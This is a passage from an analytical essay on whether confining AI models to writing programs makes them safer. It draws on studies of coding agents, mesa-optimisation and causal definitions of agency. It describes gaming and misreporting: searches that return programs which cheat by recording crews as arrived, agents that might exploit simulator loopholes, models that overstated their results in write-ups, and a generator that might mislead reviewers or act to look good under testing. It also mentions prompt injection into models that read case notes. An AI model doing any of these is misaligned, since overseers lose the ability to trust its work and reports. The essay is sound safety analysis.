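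Whether developers can keep trials harmless depends on how well they can simulate the task. Testing a Vulcan candidate on a real system can take hours, so Dwivedula and colleagues used simulators or short test runs during the search. In one case the search used an emulator and a single benchmark program to develop a rule for moving data between fast and slow memory. On real hardware, the rule beat a strong human-designed one by 14.2% on that benchmark and matched it on the other programs. A rule that the search developed on a graph-analysis program did 4% worse than the human design on that program.

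Those results are encouraging, but memory is much easier to simulate than a city. People may change how they describe emergencies once they learn how the dispatcher works. A developer can't find this out from last year's calls, and so will be tempted to experiment on the public.

### One chance to plan ahead

Confining a model to design work removes its ability to react to problems while its program runs. It can also require more foresight, because the model has one attempt and must anticipate problems that it could otherwise handle as they arose.

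The model that wrote Vulcan's scheduler for cheap cloud machines could not watch the market while the scheduler ran, so it wrote a rule for recognising changes. The rule tracks how often cheap machines have been available and the longest unbroken stretch in the last 18 periods. If availability is below 35%, or below 50% with only short stretches, the rule treats cheap machines as scarce and switches to reliable ones sooner. Otherwise it waits. Without the library's stored statistics, the search produced a rule that could not tell when cheap machines were scarce, and the full version saved about 2.6 times as much.

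This works while the possible changes fall into a few recognisable kinds. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens when they don't. Their subject is a training process that produces a neural network, but the same reasoning applies to a generator that produces a program. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. The designer has P bits to spend and must prepare for N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. It can spend bits on tuning the program in advance, which it has to divide among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on giving the program the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, which the program can apply in full to whatever situation arises. The optimisation available in each situation is then:

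(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose the designer has 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 50. If the designer uses them all on search, the program can apply 20 bits in every situation, enough to pick the best of about a million options. Tuning the program in advance instead divides the 1,000 bits among the situations, which gives 100 bits each for ten situations but only one bit each for a thousand. Tuning is better below 50 situations, and search is better above 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and real situations do have a lot in common, so a single rule such as sending the nearest free crew can handle thousands of different calls. But the toy model explains why a designer who can't return has a reason to build a program that does its own search.

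A program can instead detect cases it can't handle and refer them to a person. In a health insurance example from Trooskens and colleagues, the program sends a case to human review if a patient's blood-sugar reading falls outside a plausible range. The bird-strike program checks for the columns it needs and stops if someone has renamed one. With fallbacks like these, a designer has to foresee only the limits of what the program can handle, not every case beyond them. An ambulance program could alert the duty officer whenever crews take twice as long as it predicted.

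Some changes in the data make the program's results wrong without causing an error. If next year's file lists repair costs in thousands of dollars, the bird-strike program will run normally but produce wrong totals, or a wrong ranking if units are mixed. Pawlak and colleagues suggest comparing each new file's description with the one the model originally saw, which would catch a sudden shift in the range of costs. They haven't tested this, and it would miss a status code that kept its spelling but changed its meaning. So confinement is most useful for repeated tasks in which errors show up quickly. Trooskens and colleagues accept that work requiring adaptation to new situations may need a model at run time.

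### Programs that are agents themselves

Confining a model to design work restricts its role but doesn't by itself restrict what it builds. In Drexler's account, agents are one kind of product that AI development can supply, and a broad enough set of AI services could supply very powerful ones. A model that only writes programs could write such an agent.

This can happen without bad intentions. Simple rules can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best programs for chess and Go search through possible moves while they play. The partly readable chess program that Skalse suggested would also do this, which makes it a selection process inside a controller, the most agent-like of Demski's examples.

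A searching program can still be much safer than the model that wrote it. Suppose the dispatch program looks ten minutes ahead, compares thousands of ways to assign the free crews and picks the one with the shortest expected waits. Its objective is a written formula, and it can't consider any other kind of action. It keeps this safety advantage if reviewers can read its list of options, its objective and how far ahead it looks, and if it can't extend any of them. A program that searches over arbitrary code to run, or over messages to send to people, doesn't meet these conditions even if every line of it is clear.

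Learning causes a different problem, because the program that runs next month may not be the one that people approved. Vulcan's scheduler remembers recent events, but its rule for using them is fixed, so a reader can work out in advance how it will treat any history. A reader can't do that for a program that retrains a neural network every night. Drexler argues that learning and competence are separable, which suggests that developers can install what a system has learned without its ability to learn more. If a program has to adjust itself, developers can keep most of the benefit by letting it change only a few named numbers within stated limits.

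Other programs call a model while they run. In Trooskens and colleagues' insurance example, a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar reading, body mass index, and whether earlier treatments failed. Ordinary code then approves the request if the patient either has diabetes or has both a body mass index of at least 30 and earlier treatments that failed, and otherwise rejects it.

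The model never issues a decision, but it can cause one by marking the diabetes field "true", which guarantees approval. Format checks catch missing or impossible values but not plausible false ones. Prompt injection is also possible again because the model is once more reading outside text. Trooskens and colleagues tested a filter that caught 95.8% of injected instructions, but their test set had only 30 inputs.

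There is a strong incentive to let the program call a model as it runs. On the scanned invoices, a program that relied on fixed text patterns extracted only 20.3% of the key fields correctly, about a quarter of what the program with a model extracted. The program still limits the damage from a wrong answer, which can cause one bad approval or refusal but can't change the rules, skip a step or contact anyone. That limit disappears if the program carries out whatever instructions the model returns, because the program then only delays the model's actions.

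A developer can exclude most of these possibilities by restricting the programming language, as Anvil does. Anvil programs keep no memory of their own and can't use recursion, so they can do little planning and can't modify themselves. Hubinger and colleagues' model implies that such programs will perform worse wherever situations are too varied for fixed rules.

Reviewers who look only for search and learning can miss harmful behaviour in very simple programs. Demski warns that a controller can push the world strongly in one direction, and be badly misaligned with what people want, without doing any search. For example, a dispatch rule might assign ambulance crews to districts in proportion to the calls they completed last week. A district with more crews completes more calls, so it gets even more crews the next week, while another district gradually loses its crews. Each line of the rule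 is easy to read and sounds reasonable, so to find the fault a reviewer has to trace how the program's decisions change its later inputs.

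## How much planning it takes to write a good program

The safety case for design-time confinement treats the generator as close to a tool. In the comments under the 2023 post, Skalse called writing software a "myopic task" that a model can do without "persistent, agentic preferences". Myopic here means that the model writes the program and has no preferences about what happens afterwards. If Skalse is right, the generator could be much less of an agent than the program it writes.

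The claim is about both goals and planning. An architect can plan a bridge for three years and lose interest in it the day it opens. Similarly, a model could plan a program in great detail without having any goal that lasts beyond the job. Recent experiments show a lot about how much planning a good program takes but very little about whether the models have lasting goals.

### Why the task may not be short-sighted

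A reader of Skalse's post objected that writing a program able to do a general AI's work would probably take a general AI, and that the program might even be harder to build than the AI. Every known example of broad intelligence, whether a brain or a neural network, is a large, tangled system produced by optimisation rather than a set of written rules. Skalse accepted the point, since the proposal was never meant to avoid building a powerful AI.

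That reply defends the proposal, but it makes short-sightedness less plausible. Skalse cited Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which took a large team of experts four years to build. Skalse suggested that a fleet of AI engineers might put 1,000 subjective years of work into such a project over a weekend. Something has to divide up that work, put it in order and notice when an approach has failed. So the project as a whole isn't short-sighted, even if each engineer's task is.

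In 2021 conversations with fellow AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the danger lies in the search for plans that succeed at hard tasks, whoever carries the plans out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that discusses this argument, places the problem in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and not in the AI that acts. It says the problem also arises with an oracle, a system that only outputs plans.

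Some invented numbers show how a harder target could make a search more likely to return a program that cheats. Suppose an ambulance service wants a program that cuts the average recorded waiting time, and a search covers a million candidates. If the target is a 5% cut, perhaps 10,000 candidates reach it, ten of them through a trick such as recording crews as arrived when they are still on the road. A search that picks one of the successful candidates at random has a 0.1% chance of returning a trick. If the target is a 60% cut, perhaps only ten candidates reach it without a trick, but the ten tricks still work, so the chance rises to 50%. These chances are the same whether the searcher runs the program or hands it to somebody else. Confinement helps only because a reader may spot the trick before anyone installs the program.

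The argument can't rest on difficulty alone. Chess is very hard for people, but chess programs search for strong moves without endangering anyone because they consider only chess moves. One way to repair the argument is to require that a dangerous task be both hard and closely tied to the outside world, like starting a billion-dollar company. Ngo has questioned why the danger should begin at that level rather than with tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. Nobody in the debate has a way to calculate the threshold.

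It may also be hard to keep a search inside a safe field. In a discussion of the post *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, one participant agreed that the danger comes from AIs that try to affect the real world. But a system whose only goal is to run certain computations might also act on the world to get more computing power. A generator that tests its designs by simulation could do better with more simulations, so it would have some use for outside resources even if its goal were purely technical.

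Drexler takes the opposite view. If developers split design work into bounded tasks for separate components, no component has to plan the whole project. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply to the components as a group, since together they search for something that works. But if an ordinary program coordinates them, people can read the overall plan and change it. How much quality is lost depends on how well that program coordinates the work compared with a model that manages the project itself.

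### Two places to put the search

Suppose the ambulance service wants to improve its dispatch rule using last year's calls. It could have engineers write an outer program that manages the search and asks the model only for single edits:

1. The outer program picks one rule from its collection.
2. It sends the model that rule, the rule's score and a few calls that the rule handled badly.
3. The model returns an edited rule, and its part in that round is over.
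4. The outer program tests the new rule on last year's calls, records the score and starts again, until the budget runs out.

The model may receive a hundred such requests, but it handles each one separately. It has no record of which rules have already failed unless the outer program includes them in the request. Its only role in this selection process is to supply new candidates.

Alternatively, the service could give the job to a coding agent:

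1. A person gives the model a goal, the call records, a folder to work in and a budget for tests.
2. The model reads the records and decides what it needs to find out.
3. It writes a rule and runs tests, some of which it designed itself.
4. It studies the failures, makes notes and decides whether to revise the rule, return to an earlier version or start afresh.
5. It continues until it judges the work finished or the budget runs out.

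The coding agent's choices depend on one another over time, which is what Chan and colleagues mean by long-term planning. An agent that uses half its test budget on one idea has less left for the next. If a model only makes single edits, engineers make most of those choices when they write the outer program.

### What single edits can achieve

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) tested the single-edit approach on text games, using Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model plays poorly, and 78% of its losses in one chess competition came from illegal moves. In the part of the study closest to confining a model to design work, it wrote Python programs that played 16 one-player games without its involvement.

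The outer program kept the candidate players in a tree, in which each new version grows from the one that the model edited. To choose which version to edit next, it used Thompson sampling. This method draws a random guess at each version's promise, based on its results so far, and picks the version with the highest guess. Strong versions therefore come up often, but others still get an occasional chance. The outer program scored each version as follows, where r is the reward from the game, between 0 and 1:

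- score = 0 if the program makes an illegal move
- score = 0.5 + 0.5 × r otherwise

A program that always plays legally but achieves nothing scores 0.5, so the search rewards learning the rules before it rewards winning. The search took 89.4 rounds on average, with a limit of 256, and reached an average score of 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.878. In the final evaluation the programs' average reward was 0.870, so they did almost as well outside the search.

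GPT-5.2 averaged 0.844 at high reasoning effort when it played the same games directly, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.673 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash was therefore much better at writing programs to play the games than at playing them itself. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is closer game by game than on average, because the programs did better on three games, worse on five, and tied on eight. GPT-5.2 at high effort also played each game only five times, to limit cost, while the programs played each game 20 times.

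Lou and colleagues did not try to write complete players for two-player games. Those games require reasoning about an opponent, which usually means searching through possible moves during play. In these games, the model still chose the moves, and the code it had written only rejected illegal ones.

In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), the model had even less to work with. For each of six Atari video games, it wrote a program that played the game once, then received the program, a record of play and the score. It had at most 20 rounds and saw no versions older than the latest. In *Pong*, a program that scored −8 kept moving its paddle to the ball's current position and arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later, and the new program scored +18 in the next game.

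Most edits were less successful. Of 360 games across all the runs, 72% scored below the best earlier game in the same run, and 28% scored at least a quarter worse than the game just before. The model couldn't notice that it had undone an earlier improvement, but the outer program kept a copy of the best version. That was enough for the programs to beat a standard reinforcement learning system on all six games when it had 100,000 steps of practice, and on three of the six when it had 20 million. (In reinforcement learning, a neural network improves by trial and error.)

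For simulated walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues split the work further. The model listed quantities that might matter, such as a joint's angle or a repeating wave that sets the rhythm of the steps. A numerical search then found how strongly each quantity should influence each motor. The model got no feedback on how well its list worked, but the outer program tried several lists and kept the best result.

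A loop of this kind can find only what its editing step can produce. Ahmed and colleagues took programs that played the game *Flappy Bird* well and changed the game's physics. The programs failed in five cases, and a search that adjusted only their numbers fixed three of them. It could not fix the programs when gravity pointed upwards, because that required a differently structured program and the model was no longer being used to write programs.

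### What a coding agent adds

Fluid control is a harder test because each trial takes a lot of computing. The task is to steady a moving fluid with small jets or heaters, using a few sensors. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave coding agents 13 simulated problems and the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning systems had used. The agent first examined what it could measure and control. It then wrote a controller, ran it, stopped weak trials early (their steps still counted toward the limit) and revised the design. Finally, it removed parts that made no difference and tested the rest under new conditions. It recorded scores, plots and failed ideas in a ledger, which it read before each new proposal.

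The agents' controllers beat the best reinforcement learning system on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three. In one problem, a film of liquid flows down a surface and the sensors sit upstream of the jets. The agent wrote a controller that measures the shape of each wave and waits eleven steps before acting, so that the correction roughly coincides with the wave's arrival. Nobody had told it to include a delay. The agent planned for the wave's travel time at the design stage, and the finished program applies the delay as a fixed number.

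The ledger also carried lessons from one job to another. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, a new search started from the old controller and its ledger. It kept the controller's structure and changed a few numbers, such as cutting the delay from eleven steps to eight. After about 500 trial runs, the new controller beat the best reinforcement learning system. The ledger is memory that outlasts a task, but it isn't a lasting goal. It is a file, so people can read, edit or delete it.

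An agent that runs its own experiments needs to be given rules that the outer program can enforce in a single-edit loop. Garnier and colleagues discarded any attempt to change the simulator, copy it to look ahead, alter the reward or read hidden variables. They warn that without such rules, an agent might exploit loopholes in the simulator instead of finding a real controller.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, ran a longer test using a Tsinghua University contest in which students write programs that play newly invented games. They entered coding agents in 12 past contests, against 1,920 archived programs. Each agent worked on a game in one continuous session, with no limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It could play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and ask for 16 rankings against every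 archived program. Long sessions produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the agents kept notes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the 12 games, and no agent did in the other six. At least one agent reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions, but in only one of the six with the longest.

Planning helped the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in *Dorado*, a game in which players mine gold and recruit heroes to attack an enemy base. The model started in 41st place. It worked out that sending several heroes to one mine doesn't increase the yield, tracked when each mine was open, and rose to 14th. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes took it to third. Two other ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd, so it went back to its best version before trying something else, and it finished second. In the Atari experiment, by contrast, the model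 always edited its latest attempt, even if that attempt had made things worse.

But a simple rule can sometimes replace this planning. Yang and colleagues compared GLM-5.3's own choice of opponents with a fixed ladder, which started with the program ranked 30th and moved up towards stronger ones. The ladder did better in two of three games, and the agent's choices did better in the third. Not all of these differences are reliable, since the ladder led by 31 rating points in *Pacman*, where two runs with the same settings ended about 600 points apart. The agent's choices did better than random ones in all three games.

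More time didn't help much either. When GLM-5.3 got three times the budget on four games where it was weak, it improved its rank in two, from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th. In the other two it never beat its earlier best.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues left nearly the whole process to a coding agent. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read the source code of a simulated world, write a program to act in it and test the program in up to 1,600 trial runs per task. Each session covered four tasks, so the agent also managed its work across them. Its programs beat a standard reinforcement learning system on 15 of 16 tasks, often after far less practice. In a maze with a locked door, the agent reached the target after 1,789 steps of experience, while the best learning system needed 400,000.

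The agent learned from failures much as a human engineer would. For example, a two-legged walking robot kept falling because its body moved ahead of the supporting foot. The agent lowered a speed threshold in two rules from 0.29 to 0.22 so that the robot switched legs sooner, and it stayed upright in the next example. The programs were still weak at precise movement. In separate tests that allowed recorded data but no trial runs, they averaged 59.9 on simulated running and hopping, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

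The same study contains the clearest evidence on when an agent needs to test its work. On six tasks that involved following written instructions in a small grid world, the agent had no examples and could not run anything, but the programs it wrote from the source code and the task description succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues also had it adapt existing programs to new conditions in one revision, again without running them. In the grid worlds, programs that had mostly failed under the new conditions succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs after the revision. In battles from the computer game *StarCraft II*, the results depended on the size of the armies. A program for eight soldiers against nine won 94% of battles with ten against eleven after one revision, but only 14% with five against six and none with 27 against 30.

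The closest direct comparison between single edits and a coding agent comes from caching experiments in which Dwivedula and colleagues tried both methods with the same model. The coding agent's best gain was larger than the fifty-round search's, but the agent's results varied more and its code had more serious faults.

The studies mostly measure the length of a run in revisions, trials or tokens, not hours. They differ greatly in how much work the model did and how much it decided for itself.

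| Study | Length of the work on one task | What the model decided | What people or an outer program decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 89 revisions on average, 256 at most | The content of each edit | Which version to edit, how to test it, when to stop |
| Ahmed and colleagues (Atari) | 20 revisions at most, about 80,000 tokens | The content of each edit | How to test it, which version to keep, when to stop |
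| Garnier and colleagues | The same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning, about $12 in model fees | The design, the experiments, when to abandon a trial, what to simplify | The score, the budget, what the agent may touch |
| Yang and colleagues | 128 matches and 16 rankings, about 61 million tokens for Opus 5.5 | The design, the opponents, when to ask for a ranking, what to write down | The score, the budget, stopping at first place |
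| Zhang and colleagues | 1,600 trial runs at most, $1 to $26 in model fees | What to read, the design, when to test and revise | The score, the budget, the size of a full test, when to stop |

Opus 5.5 used roughly 750 times as many tokens on a contest game as the model in the Atari experiment did on a video game. The difference in new thinking was smaller, because a coding agent rereads its session at every step. In Zhang and colleagues' *StarCraft II* tasks, about 99% of the tokens the agent read were repeats of earlier text.

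### Design work on a larger scale

The most demanding design project so far produced a mathematical proof, which performs no actions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work.

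A finished proof needs no supervision, and software can check every step. Judged by its run-time behaviour, it is very safe. Yet producing it took a huge organised search, in which something had to divide the work and decide which lines of attack to drop. It is unclear how much of the strategy came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

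Ordinary research tasks show how uneven these abilities are. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This is the opposite of what one would expect if writing software were a uniformly simple, tool-like job. Monitoring a training run is closer to control, while writing serving code is design work, the stage a confined model would be limited to.

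Agents can also run a long project without finding the insight it needs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so an agent's own account of its design may not be a reliable basis for reviewing it.

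### Which design tasks need an agent

Skalse's claim holds for a useful class of programs. If a program is short, can be scored automatically and takes little time and compute to test, an outer program can do the planning, and the model need only improve one version at a time. The dispatch rule fits this description as long as last year's calls are a fair test. The caching rules, the Atari players and many one-player games fit it too. The model in such a loop needs no memory, no tools and no control over the experiments, so Drexler's division into bounded tasks works well. People can read the outer program, which makes the search easier to inspect than an agent's session.

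Some tasks need even less planning. The grid-world programs were written in a single attempt without tests, because the source code of the simulated world contained all the relevant information. A coding agent wrote them, but the work required good reading and reasoning more than a long series of decisions.

An agent is more useful when tests are scarce, because someone then has to choose the most informative ones. This was true of the contest games, which had only 16 full rankings, and the fluid problems, which needed computationally demanding simulations. A fixed rule such as the ladder of opponents can make some of these choices, but engineers have to know a sensible rule in advance. An agent also helps when a program has many interacting parts, or when nobody knows at the start which measurements matter. A complete redesign of a city's emergency service would have all these features.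 Somebody would have to learn how hospitals, crews and callers affect one another before an outer program could usefully score designs.

Even in these cases, nothing in the experiments suggests that an agent needs goals that outlast the task. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study kept going because they were instructed to stop only after reaching a target or receiving a stop notice. The contest agents stopped when they reached first place or used up their rankings. But none of the studies looked for hidden goals in the models, and a model with such goals could have produced the same programs.

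None of the experiments tests the kind of task that worries Yudkowsky most. The games, the fluids and the proof were isolated from the outside world, though some were very hard, and the emergency service is closely tied to the world but has modest aims. A design task that is both very hard and closely tied to the world, such as a program to run a large company, would be the most likely to need an agent at the design stage. It would also give the search the most ways to succeed that its reviewers would not have wanted.

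## Whether the process that makes a program counts as part of the agent

An ambulance service can read every rule in a forty-line dispatch program, but the process that chose those rules may have involved days of planning. Ferreira's scheme does not class such a program as an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) likewise excludes static expert systems, the kind of program that Skalse suggested for medical advice, because they don't learn and rely on predefined responses. Both classifications consider only the finished program. If the program and its generator together form an agent, a safety case that examines only the program is incomplete.

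### Adapting to a changed world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gives the most useful account of such cases. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world.

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a profitable price, by contrast, would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. Watching the rock and the firm succeed does not reveal this difference. An observer has to ask what each would do if the world worked differently and, in the firm's case, if it knew about the change.

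Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

```
Rules:    decision rule  <----  ice (p)  and  cheese odds (q)
               |                   |                |
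               v                   v                v
Events:     choice  --------->  position  ----->  cheese or not
```

The bottom row shows the events in a single run, which Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables. The top row shows the mechanism variables, which determine how each event follows from the one before. The left-pointing arrow in the top row indicates an agent. If the cheese odds change and the mouse knows it, the mouse's decision rule changes too.

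If the ice melts before the mouse settles on a rule, the mouse can take this into account. If it melts afterwards, the mouse is stuck with its rule, even if the rule no longer makes sense. Kenton and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. When a model writes a program at design time, the dividing line is when the model finishes writing, so a bridge closure can alter the dispatch program only if it happens before then.

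### The mouse as a program

Suppose a generator writes the mouse's decision rule as a program. It knows the values of p and q, and its whole program is "go right". The mouse finds the cheese if it reaches the right square and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose somebody moves the cheese, so that q falls to 0.1. The frozen program still goes right, and its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. A generator that is given the new value of q would replace the program with "go left", which succeeds with probability 0.70. Including the generator gains an average of 40 more pieces of cheese per 100 runs.

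Smaller changes may not show whether a system adapts. If q falls only to 0.6, going right succeeds with probability 0.55 and going left with 0.45, so a rewritten program would be identical to the old one. The difference between these probabilities is (2p − 1) × (2q − 1), which changes sign only when p or q crosses 0.5. A test of adaptation has to change the world enough to make a different policy worthwhile.

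### Thermostats, frozen networks and live models

A thermostat switches on the heater when a room gets cold. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room instead. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its creation process is therefore an agent. (A creation process is whatever produced a system and would have produced a different one had circumstances differed.)

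They reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by reinforcement. Once training ends, the network's policy won't change even if its actions start to have different effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the whole training process. By the same reasoning, the forty-line dispatch program is an agent only when taken together with its generator.

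This seems to prove too much, because a frontier model that dispatches ambulances live, as in arrangement A, usually has fixed parameters too. But a language model can adapt without changing its parameters, because people can teach it things in the prompt, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*. That is how the model in arrangement A could reroute crews after a caller told it about the closed tunnel, while the dispatch program could not.

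Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the causal definition into three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say that language models adapt to context and that thermostats don't adapt at all. On this account, moving from arrangement A to arrangement B removes an adaptive system from run time, which is a benefit in addition to making the impact less direct.

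It is also much clearer when a program's policy becomes fixed than when a model's does. In a critique of the paper, Roman Leventov objected that agents capable of reflection, including people, can switch policies in response to a single event. A model that reads each call as it comes in may do the same, so an inspector can't be sure that the model still follows the policy it followed yesterday.

### Designers who can return

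A thermostat considered together with its creation process passes the test even if its designers died decades ago, because the test depends on what they would have done.

Suppose two ambulance services install identical dispatch programs, then one cancels its contract for the program generator and the other keeps it on call. Both programs would have been different if the cities had been different, but only the second will be replaced if its city changes. Using the numbers from the mouse example, the first service is stuck at 0.30, while the second can return to 0.70.

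The difference also affects whether a correction lasts. Suppose staff at both services find that the program neglects one district and delete the rule responsible. At the first service, the rule stays deleted. At the second, the next version may neglect the district again through a different rule if doing so improves the score the generator optimizes. Either creation process explains why its program does what it does, but one that continues can also undo the effect of a correction without anyone intending it.

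In the comments on *Discovering agents*, the LessWrong post that introduced the paper, someone asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. In this respect it resembles the thermostat, which "inherits its agency" from the people who designed it. The author contrasted such systems with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably aren't quite. By this distinction, a dispatch program whose generator is no longer available has only inherited agency.

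### Four conditions and a choice of frame

If adding the generator turns a non-agent into an agent, then whether the system counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgment about agency depends on a choice of this kind. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier work in philosophy, and claim that each requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

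- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity.
- **Source of action.** An agent originates what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose method can find an agent or miss it depending on which variables the modeller includes.
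- **Goals.** An agent has goals or norms that regulate its behaviour. But an observer can describe anything as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent steers its experience in light of its goals. A fixed policy gives different responses to different inputs, which looks adaptive. It also gives the same response whenever the same input returns, which looks rigid.

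The conditions give different results for arrangement B depending on the boundary.

| Condition | Boundary around the program | Boundary around the program, generator and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Clear, since the program is a file with known inputs | Unclear, since somebody must decide which staff and which tools belong |
| Source of action | The program picks each crew, using rules from outside | The rules come from inside the boundary |
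| Goals | Shorter drives, if one reads the formula as a goal | Shorter waits, or whatever the generator's score rewards |
| Adaptivity | Responds to each call but never changes its rules | Changes the rules when the city changes |

Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave the mathematics for later. Kenton and colleagues had already given a small formal example about design work. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three steps, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If it omits the readings, the goal becomes getting that thermometer built.

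The last case matters for a generator. An analyst who records which programs the generator writes and which ones staff install, but not what happens to callers, will conclude that the generator aims at installation. That may be true, but the analyst's model couldn't reveal any other aim, and adding more records of installed programs wouldn't show whether the generator cares about callers.

The answer depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of taste. A passenger walking along a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, but someone judging the danger of jumping off needs the speed relative to the ground.

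### Choosing a boundary for a safety question

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One candidate is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that it makes sense to treat a system as an agent when doing so helps to predict it. For safety, the useful predictions concern what happens when something changes or somebody intervenes. A reasonable rule is to include everything that would respond to the change within the period that matters.

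The program alone is the right system to study when predicting what will happen tonight if the tunnel floods and nobody will rewrite the program before morning. Predicting whether neglect of a district will return after staff delete a rule requires including the generator and the score it works towards. How quickly the program and generator together can respond depends on how often the program is regenerated, so the right system to study may change when a service starts to update its program more often.

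Drawing the agent's boundary too narrowly can make a system look safer than it is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. The developer would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. In a simple diagram of this setup, the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually build such user models from past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. The process that produced the user model therefore lets the recommender's policy depend on how people's opinions shift. A dispatch simulator built from past calls could have the same flaw if callers had already learned to exaggerate their symptoms to an earlier dispatcher.

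Drawing an agent's boundary too widely hides conflicts inside it. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a human and a robot with exactly the same goal, it wrongly merged the two into one agent. Similarly, an analysis that treats a service's generator, reviewers and managers as a single agent devoted to shorter waits can't describe the generator misleading the reviewers, because both are parts of the same agent.

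The causal approach also offers a test of what a system aims at. The mouse cares about the ice only because its own position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the cheese arrived regardless of position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. An ambulance service could test a generator the same way in simulation. Normally, recorded waits depend on when crews arrive. Suppose the service tells the generator that every wait will be recorded as eight minutes, whatever the crews do, and then changes the roads. A generator that still rewrites its rules to get crews there sooner was aiming at fast arrivals, while one that stops was aiming at the records. A capable model might recognise the experiment and adjust its behaviour to look good, so continued rewriting would be weaker evidence of its aim than stopping.

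### Whether the definition includes too much

Leventov also objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find "a thermostat with its creation process" a strange sort of object, and suggested a different word, such as "consequentialist". A different word would not solve the problem, because a chair would qualify too. If people had longer legs, carpenters would make chairs higher, so a chair with its carpenter is an agent in the same sense as a dispatch program with its generator. Almost everything people make on purpose passes the test, and most of it is harmless.

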